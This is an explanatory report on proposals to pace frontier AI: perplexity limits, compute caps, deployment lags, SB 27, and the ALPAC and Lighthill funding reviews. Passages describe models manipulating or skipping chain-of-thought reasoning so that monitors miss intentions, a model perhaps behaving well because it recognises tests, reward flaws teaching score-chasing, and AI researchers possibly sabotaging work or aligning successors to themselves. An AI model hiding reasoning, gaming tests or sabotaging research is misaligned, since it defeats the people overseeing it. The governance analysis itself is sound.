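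A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki explains that OpenAI tries to train models on the results of this reasoning without rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. The model then has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there, so a monitor that reads the reasoning may catch it. But OpenAI's tests show that this method is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and better pretraining lets them do more without writing any reasoning down.

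This gives Pachocki a good reason to limit pretraining in particular, because a fall in log-perplexity is a sign of the same improvement that weakens the monitors. Log-perplexity can also be measured before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark.

Log-perplexity also improves on training compute as a measure because it reflects gains from better methods. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but their log-perplexity scores still reflect their gains in prediction. For this reason, Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, considers perplexity much better than compute alone, though not necessarily the right measure for pacing.

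### Altman and Brockman's two principles

Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November connected the measure to a broader proposal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises its two principles:

- Companies should limit how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.
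- Before passing each threshold, a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman don't say what the threshold should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Pachocki's essay doesn't give a number for the first threshold either.

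They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", which is hard to reconcile with their first principle. An IQ score compares a person with other people, but log-perplexity has no useful human baseline. People are poor at guessing the next token, so a model can easily beat them at it and still be a worse programmer. To limit AI relative to people, companies would need other tests to show what a model at 0.70 can do that people can't.

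Altman hopes the companies can discuss perplexity as part of the standards they agreed to develop under the White House accord. Kaplan says companies could adopt the proposal individually. Adopting it individually might reduce the antitrust problem.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Each company has its own tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. A model with shorter tokens makes more predictions, and each prediction tends to be easier. The table compares two imaginary models on the same 1,000-character text.

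| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total error | 200 | 208 |
| Error per character | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Model A predicts the text better, even though model B has the better score per token. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop B's developer and let A's continue. Multiplying the score per token by the number of tokens and dividing by the number of characters corrects this. Researchers often divide by the text's size in bytes instead, which gives bits per byte.

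David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Without an adjustment for this, Anthropic's models would seem closer to the limit than they are. Several people at OpenAI quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. They are right about the adjustment, but Manheim thinks a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

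The problem may also affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser has about twice as many possible tokens, so it usually divides a text into fewer of them. If it used 5% fewer, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and the change of tokeniser would partly explain the apparent standstill between the two models.

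Even with the same tokeniser, two companies would need the same test text for their losses to be comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves. A shared text would still favour models whose training data resembles it. For this reason, when Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on the public datasets of different years in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they compared the models using tests of ability instead of loss on a fixed text.

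### Did pretraining really speed up in 2026?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The test text is code, and developers now train models on more code, so scores could improve faster on code than on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that the measurement explains the bend, but acknowledges that OpenAI's test set is small.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Vladimir Ivanov, offers some evidence against Ord's point about code. Ivanov measured open-weight models on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, all from after the models' training data ended. The scores on the three collections were closely correlated, and his main result did not depend on which one he used. But OpenAI may have changed its data in ways that the developers of open-weight models did not.

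If the bend is real, OpenAI may simply have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed its problems, so the gains from two years of research arrived at once. The scores fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Catching up would produce a steep fall for a while, but it would give no reason to expect the same slope in 2027.

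The fall in Anthropic's scores has sped up less than the fall in OpenAI's. On Anthropic's own scale, the score fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, it fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview to 0.225 for the newest internal model, or about 0.043 a year. That is 2.4 times as fast, compared with seven times at OpenAI. The best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 0.237, so released models account for only about half of the recent fall.

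The Epoch index didn't speed up as sharply as OpenAI's log-perplexity either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research. Whatever the cause, the mismatch is a problem for a limit, because a fall of 0.05 may bring a different gain in ability each time.

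### Kaplan's three objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. The table lists OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

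| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their index scores are 22 points apart. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A regulator can therefore infer that a model with a low loss is probably capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

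The second drawback is an instance of Goodhart's law. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to make the score worse with little harm to the finished model. A developer could change how training slows down towards its end, add other training objectives, or format the test text in a way the model isn't used to. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a capability index, however, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results.

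A developer can evade the limit by making a model slightly worse at predicting text. Suppose a model's true log-perplexity is 0.68, but its developer has trained it to give a probability of one in a million to a formatting mark that makes up 1% of the text. Each mark adds an error of 13.8, which raises the measured score to about 0.81, so the model passes a rule that bars scores below 0.70. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

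In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thinks it is surely easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely affecting the capabilities its developer cares about. Manheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game, although deliberately worsening a model's predictions on a known dataset would be trivial. Both can be right, because a company that would otherwise have little reason to spoil its model's predictions has a strong one when it risks crossing a limit.

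Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. They could train a smaller base model and then train it much more afterwards, or move ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. A flaw in the reward for even one environment can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave.

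As evidence, Kaplan published results from an automated audit of four models that went through later training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests and may have behaved well for that reason. The comparison also leaves out the case Kaplan is worried about, a small model that received much heavier reinforcement learning. The results suggest that a stronger base model helps with alignment, but they don't show how much harm the extra reinforcement learning would do.

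Pachocki's worry about hidden reasoning, however, supports such a limit, and Kaplan concedes part of it. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without a written chain of thought as their loss falls, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 can control its chain of thought better than earlier models. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors also improve with better pretraining. He may be right, but better monitors don't help much when a model doesn't write down its reasoning.

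### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov's study roughly estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula based on a model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity, corrected for tokenisers, explains 90% of the variation in the models' Epoch index scores. At the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall.

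On these figures, progress at fixed perplexity is 52% as fast as usual, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that also held for closed frontier models, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The true effect could be smaller, because a company that couldn't improve its pretraining would move its researchers and computing power to later stages. Ivanov says he isn't sure the trend would hold after that change. He adds that halving the pace would still be better than doing nothing, and might be the right amount of slowing.

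Stein-Perlman's main objection is that companies would keep learning how to build better models while they waited. Capability could then jump once somebody lifted the limit or a rival stole the accumulated methods. He prefers caps on the computing power used for research, which would slow that learning. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Manheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough, and would start by halting all training until companies have agreed on rules.

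Other responses were more favorable. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible systems for pacing AI. Mowshowitz thinks it gives at best half the picture but wants every frontier company to publish its scores, even if outsiders can't yet compare them between companies. He also complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but didn't name a concrete alternative. Kaplan published an alternative four days later, along with a curve.

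### What a workable version would need

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures that cover what it misses:

- the general capability of the finished model, on an index such as Epoch's
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved

Embedded evaluators, whom OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit, could check these figures on models that nobody outside the company can use. Kaplan also supports the waiting period in Amodei's November outline. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that AI's share of the development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. This set of measures is harder to evade than a single number, but Kaplan hasn't proposed a level for any of them at which a company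 would have to stop.

Measuring loss would require a shared test text that no company has trained on. The text should include more than code, and an outside body should keep it secret and replace it regularly. AI now writes much of the code at leading companies, so this body would also have to make sure that one company's models hadn't written the text, because related models would probably predict it more easily. Scores should be per character or per byte.

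An evaluator would have to run the test inside each company on the base model, before reinforcement learning changes it. The rules would need to define where pretraining ends, so that a company couldn't avoid the limit by giving the same training another name. To catch a company that deliberately made its model's predictions worse, the evaluator could briefly train a copy on similar text and see whether its score improves suspiciously fast. Any limit on prediction would also need to be paired with a limit on the finished model's capability, because otherwise another model like o3 could comply.

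The milestone for lifting the limit needs as much detail as the limit itself. "A successor to CoT monitors" could describe almost any new tool. A more specific condition would require monitors to catch a stated share of the misbehaviour that independent testers plant, including in tasks where the model writes down no reasoning. Someone other than the company would have to judge whether it had met that condition, and have the authority to stop its next training run if it hadn't.

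## The proposals to cap research compute and delay internal use

A limit on how well models predict text would still let companies research better ways to build them. In November 2026, Romeo Dean, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposed limiting that research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts, called verified compute allocation disclosures, of how they use their computing power, and then cut the share that goes to making AI more capable.

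*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any attempt to slow AI down, short of switching the chips off, needs verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute. Without them, a company could break the rules on unmonitored computers. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a delay before staff can use a new model.

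### Accounting for the chips

A company would first log the GPU-hours used by every job on its computers (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). For a research job, the log would also record the owner, which chips the job used and when, and its code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would link to that agent and to any jobs and agents that the job itself started. An auditor could then trace a job back to its purpose even if thousands of agents were launching work. For a job that runs a finished model, the company would also log the model and the amount of text. It would keep the transcript unless it had agreed not to retain the user's data.

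The company would then convert time on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and sort the jobs using AI classifiers and human judgement. Spare chips, machines that are down and newly installed racks count as idle. The table gives Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company's accounts before and after it moves computing power away from capability research.

| Use | Before | After |
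|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer requests that feed into training count towards the capability total, which falls from 66% to 20%.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the shares every two weeks, with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the "other research" category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of the work in that category, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise from the company's description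 that the project was mislabelled.

Companies could at first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to move soon to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial filings, because executives and directors would then check the figures more carefully. Anthropic's unaudited figures for one week in July are an early step in this direction.

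### Where capability research begins

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training better models, and using models internally for any of these. They admit that the definition isn't crisp. Some hard cases show how it would work:

- A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is capability research, because a reliable model is more useful as well as safer.
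- An internal coding agent is doing capability research when it writes code for a training experiment, but not when it builds a tool to detect misuse.
- A test of a model's hacking ability is other research if staff use it to choose safeguards. If they use it to choose between training methods, it is capability research.
- Answering a customer's question is customer service unless the company later trains a model on the answer or a paraphrase of it.

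Such a broad rule is hard to exploit, but it would restrict safety research. Much alignment work also improves the product, so it would have to compete with ordinary capability research for compute under the cap. A narrower rule would protect that work but make it easier for companies to relabel capability research as exempt. Dean and Larsen think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt share for work that greatly advances capability.

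An earlier proposal avoided much of this sorting. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested reserving a minimum share, for example 25%, for safety work, alongside the 70% for outside customers. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would have little reason to use it for valuable capability research that their rivals could then read. The two minimums would leave at most 5% for everything else.

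### What a 15% cap would do

Suppose a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, as in the table, and the government caps that share at 15%. Its research compute falls by a factor of 64/15, or about 4.3. But the company keeps buying chips. If its total computing power triples every year, its research compute returns to the old level after:

ln(4.3) / ln(3) ≈ 1.3 years

The company would then be using as much compute for research as before the cap, but without the cap it would be using 4.3 times as much. To hold research compute at the reduced level, the government would have to lower the cap to 5% after one year and about 1.7% after two.

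The cap might slow progress by less than a factor of 4.3. In the formula that Tadepalli borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, progress in methods scales with research compute to the power of 0.45, so a 4.3-fold cut in compute alone would make that progress about 1.9 times slower. But the cap also covers the AI agents that do much of the research. If all research labour fell by the same factor as compute, progress in methods would be 4.3 times slower. Human researchers would keep working, so the real figure should be between the two.

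*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a lasting slowdown in the growth of computing power. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A fixed percentage cap differs because it cuts research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. By the same reasoning, it would postpone each level of capability without permanently slowing the trend. The model assumes that AI can't set off runaway improvement through better software alone, though supporters of a cap worry, among other things, that it could.

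Larsen and Dean roughly estimate, in a blog post presenting the same plan, that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) by about a year. The calculation above makes this plausible. A company whose research compute is cut by a factor of 4.3 has about as much as it had 1.3 years earlier, but it keeps its staff and what they have learned since. The estimate would be too high if the cap started late or if a company near the frontier escaped it.

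Larsen and Dean aren't very confident in any detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the year to put in place a more durable policy, such as an international agreement.

### Checking the accounts

A company's own logs can be misleading even if nobody lies, because staff choose how to describe their work and a cap gives them a reason to prefer some descriptions to others. Dean and Larsen think basic logging and disclosure would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under heavy pressure to cheat.

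How much that error matters depends on what the 6% refers to. If it means 6% of all computing power, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%. Its research compute would have fallen by a factor of 3 instead of 4.3, and would return to its old level in one year instead of 1.3 years. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be under 16% and the error would hardly matter.

### Making new models wait

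Under a deployment lag, a company can train a new model immediately but must wait before using it to help build the next one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) defines an X-month lag as a rule that AI research may use only models at least X months old, or models no more capable than those. A freeze bars researchers from using any model above a chosen level of capability, however old it is.

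Proposed waits vary widely. Lifland and colleagues suggested nine months in August. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, according to Parekh. At the Epoch index's recent pace of 14 points a year, nine months of progress is about 10.5 points, 90 days about 3.5, and 14 days about half a point.

The effect of a wait also depends on how quickly companies would otherwise produce new models. If a model takes six months to build, a 90-day wait means researchers spend half that time with a slightly older assistant. But if AI could cut the work to two weeks, the same wait would mean that each round of building a model and using it to build the next took more than three months. Older models could keep doing research during the wait, so progress wouldn't stop.

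annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a version that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. It could continue training the model. Blocking training as well would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and unused research ideas would pile up. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

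The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that companies should have to release a model to the public before using it for their own AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, understands the aim but fears the incentives would be too perverse. A company in a hurry to use a model for research would have a reason to release it before it was safe.

### Caps and lags compared

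| | Cap on research compute | Deployment lag | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it slows research | immediately | increasingly, as AI does more of the work | once new models pass the chosen level |
| What can keep growing | total computing power, and the ability of the AI doing research | computing power for experiments, and the ability of the older models in use | computing power for experiments |
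| What auditors check | how much computing power goes to each use | which models do AI research | which models do AI research, and how capable they are |

Lifland and Dean think caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, but say they may change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run. They think the options are close enough that if one is clearly more feasible, people should push for that one.

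Lifland doesn't think lags are easier to check than caps, even though nobody has to measure how a company divides its computing power. Auditors would have to account for all of that computing power to make sure no internal job was running a restricted model. They would also have to check that the company wasn't getting around the lag by doing its research through its own public product or another company's. If the lag still allowed safety work, much of the problem of definition would remain, because auditors would have to decide which uses of the model counted.

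Both policies slow the discovery of better methods, which Lifland considers a large advantage over merely delaying training runs. Like Stein-Perlman, Lifland worries that unused improvements would build up if only training runs were delayed.

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety lead, would rather block internal deployment than reallocate computing power. He mostly has in mind a system in which what a company may do with a model depends on a risk assessment. A company would then have a reason to make its model safer, because it could use the model sooner. Under a fixed cap on research compute, it gets 15% however careful it is. In their August proposal, Lifland and colleagues also argued that restricting internal use delays the point at which AI systems doing the research could sabotage it or align the next model to themselves instead of to people.

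The weakness of Hubinger's approach is that it relies on risk assessments. Lifland and colleagues described a similar system as their best guess at the ideal one, with a limit such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. But nobody can measure that risk the way an auditor measures GPU-hours, and they warned that the system is vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government because it depends on judgement. A cap works even if nobody knows which model is dangerous, so it is safer while risk assessments are poor.

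### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would both cap research compute and delay internal use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) strongly support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but their paper, *Analyzing SB 27*, also gives the most detailed account of the bill's weaknesses.

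The two limits apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From 1 April 2027, these developers could use no more than a set percentage of their computing power for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. They also couldn't use a frontier model to automate research until a set period had passed since the last change to its weights, though in the meantime they could train it, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. The bill leaves the percentage and the period blank for now.

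Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power among reducing risks, doing research and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The reports would describe model capabilities and include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing power for safety.

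Independent verification would not become compulsory until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator would have no power to audit companies before then. The state would therefore have to rely largely on companies' own statements to enforce the cap during the period when it is supposed to matter most. Only the Attorney General could seek fines, which could reach $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day.

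Lifland and colleagues worry most about an exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. They think a new model below that size can probably already beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. The problem looks smaller if, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. That is a factor of about 2.4 over six months, so a new model just under 10²⁵ FLOP would match a six-month-old model trained with about 2.4 × 10²⁵. If the best older models used close to 10²⁶, the exemption would not yet help developers much. But Anthropic's recent disclosure suggests that some leading models used far less, and methods may now be improving faster than sixfold a year. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing the exemption, which would eliminate the problem.

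The cap may also start too late. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and one forecaster's median is May, a month after the cap would begin. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might gain a year or so, but they call that quite optimistic.

Passing the bill in time would be difficult. White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the session begins in earnest on 4 January, which leaves less than three months before the April date. New California laws usually take effect in January, so the bill would also need to qualify for an exception. Congress could override it too. According to Newsweek, a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced the draft.

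Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of the bill. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have expressed support for new AI measures, although this doesn't commit either of them to SB 27. According to Mowshowitz, some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly support SB 27. He endorses it too, but would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now considers that risk worth taking because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

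### Cost, definitions and relocation

A cap would cost companies less at first than a halt, because they could sell the computing power they no longer used for research. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share of computing power used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift more computing power from research to running models, but adds that a cynic might say this is because Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A company whose business depends on having the best model would give up more. Its customers would get more use of existing models but would wait longer for better ones.

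Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether capability research is the right place to cut. In Gan's economic model, a regulator tries to reduce the chance of a catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any capability can be delayed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers that chance from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the chance assumed at full speed. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

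This weakens the case for a plan that gives customers more computing power. But the model's deadlines for each capability rule out long delays, which limits what a cut in capability research could achieve. The starting probabilities are also assumptions. And Larsen and Dean want the extra year mainly to allow time to agree on a more durable policy, and that benefit does not depend on how much safety research companies do.

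Leicht mainly objects that limits on computing power seem fairly easy to game. He would prepare three kinds of limit and use them in sequence: limits on resources, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on the rate of progress. Measuring the rate of progress would at least show whether the cap was working. If a company reported a 15% share but its models kept improving as fast as before, auditors would have good reason to recheck its accounts.

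SB 27 creates a further problem by letting each developer choose how to count operations. Developers with many types of chip could choose the method that gives the lowest research share. Lifland and colleagues consider this both gameable and unfair, since developers with fewer types of chip have less room to lower their share this way. A common conversion table would fix much of the problem.

A percentage cap also favours companies with more chips. If one company has three times as much computing power as another, a 15% cap allows it three times as much research compute, and either company can raise its limit by buying more chips. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee known as roon has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its percentage caps, but supports other provisions. A fixed limit in H100-hours would remove this incentive to buy chips and keep research compute from growing back,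 but it would give large and small companies the same allowance.

Research could also move to companies the law doesn't cover. Under SB 27, a start-up could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the start-up's computing power wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the developer. Legislators could reduce this risk by counting research that a covered developer pays for or later acquires towards its cap, but they would have trouble regulating ideas that simply spread. Mowshowitz expects the objection that rules for frontier companies alone are designed to favour those companies. He replies that the bill would put them at a disadvantage, and start-ups' freedom from its limits supports his claim.

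Moving research to another state or country would not help a company much if the cap applied to all its computing power, which Dean and Larsen's accounts would cover wherever the chips are. A company could try to leave American jurisdiction altogether, but China, for example, has far fewer chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Data centres in friendly countries are a more realistic destination, and California would find them harder to audit than the federal government would.

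## Research funding as a way to change direction

Funders can change the direction of AI by choosing which research to pay for. Unlike caps and delays, which limit what companies may do, this requires no power over companies. It is the usual way to put differential technology development into practice.

Funders have also turned away from whole branches of AI. A critical review of progress in 1966 helped to cut research budgets in the United States, and another in 1973 did the same in Britain. These two reviews had an effect because their readers controlled much of the field's money. Most of the measurements described so far have no comparable effect on record.

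### The ALPAC report on machine translation

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American government agencies funded research on translating Russian documents by computer. In October 1963 the head of the National Science Foundation (NSF), Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee to advise the NSF, the Defense Department and the CIA on this work. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, according to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), a history of the episode.

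ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepts two reasons for public support: scientific interest, or a clear promise of saving money or meeting a practical need. It concludes that most of the work had a practical aim and judges it by the second standard. It therefore begins with human translators, and finds no shortage of them. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government was spending only about $13 million a year on translation, so there wasn't much to save.

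The committee also cited a test of how well people could read computer translations of Russian papers. The table compares their results with those of readers who had an ordinary human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, straight from the computer | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by a person | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
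| Earth sciences, straight from the computer | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by a person | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Uncorrected output often left the reader to choose between words, as in "sun/sunny/solar activity". Correcting it took so long that the Air Force's system needed 109 days for an average document. Outside translators usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words, or 78 days for a paper of 10,000 words. Including the cost of readers' time, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper than uncorrected output for any document with more than 20 readers.

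ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended work on tools for human translators, such as specialised glossaries, and on better ways to judge translations. Some reviewers feared that agencies would take the report as a reason to stop all funding for research on computers and language. Pierce therefore added a statement recommending $2.5 million to $3 million a year for basic research in computational linguistics.

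Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Winfred Lehmann, who led a project at the University of Texas, recalls in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that the money stopped abruptly. But Nelson (1967) reported that the agencies had already been cutting back for four or five years. Georgetown University's project, which ALPAC criticised by name, had received nothing since 1963. Other projects continued after the report, including Lehmann's, which ran until 1975 and resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. The report seems to have deepened and prolonged a decline that had already begun.

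Research continued in Europe and Japan, and American government support began to recover only in the 1990s. ALPAC printed sample output from prototypes, one of which was probably a forerunner of Systran, a system the European Commission later used to translate official documents.

### Lighthill's survey of AI

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion. The largest British group, at Edinburgh, wanted an expensive American computer, and its senior members were quarrelling. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, Howe (2007), who headed one of the research groups there, attributes the review to those quarrels.

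Lighthill's opinion was less independent than it looked. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) shows from Lighthill's papers that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite strong.

Lighthill had no background in AI and ran no tests. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and charged £491.40 for 39 days' work. His survey, published in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), divides the field into three categories:

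- **A**, advanced automation, included practical aims such as speech recognition and machine translation.
- **C**, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, used computers to model how brains work.
- **B**, the bridge between them, consisted of robots and general problem-solving programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job.

He compared the results with what researchers had promised and with what ordinary engineering had achieved over the same 25 years. Engineers had used conventional methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had satisfied regulators that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Computer manufacturers had spent heavily on chess programs, which played like good amateurs at a county club.

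Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. If a problem offers 30 choices at every step, a program looking four steps ahead has to examine 810,000 sequences, and one looking eight steps ahead has to examine about 656 billion. A computer 900 times as fast could look only two steps further in the same time. Programs avoided this problem when people gave them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and Lighthill concluded that AI worked only in those conditions. He expected categories A and C to make good progress by joining the fields that used their results, and category B to wither.

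Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected in a reply published with the survey. He argued that category B was basic research with its own aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that the other two categories could hardly make progress without it.

Lighthill's survey made no costed recommendations, so it is hard to say which grants ended because of it. But British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for about a decade. Lighthill had left out a summary because he thought such a report was useful only to people who read all of it. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) says the effect was strongest among the great majority who hadn't read it all. The survey's reputation gave committees a reason to refuse funding. Martin Lam, who had sat on a government research board, remembered that its undecided members were grateful for anyone with a strong opinion.

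### Alvey and the return of public money

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build a new kind of computer. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme. Its budget was £350 million over five years, of which the government provided £200 million and industry the rest (Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow*, 1986).

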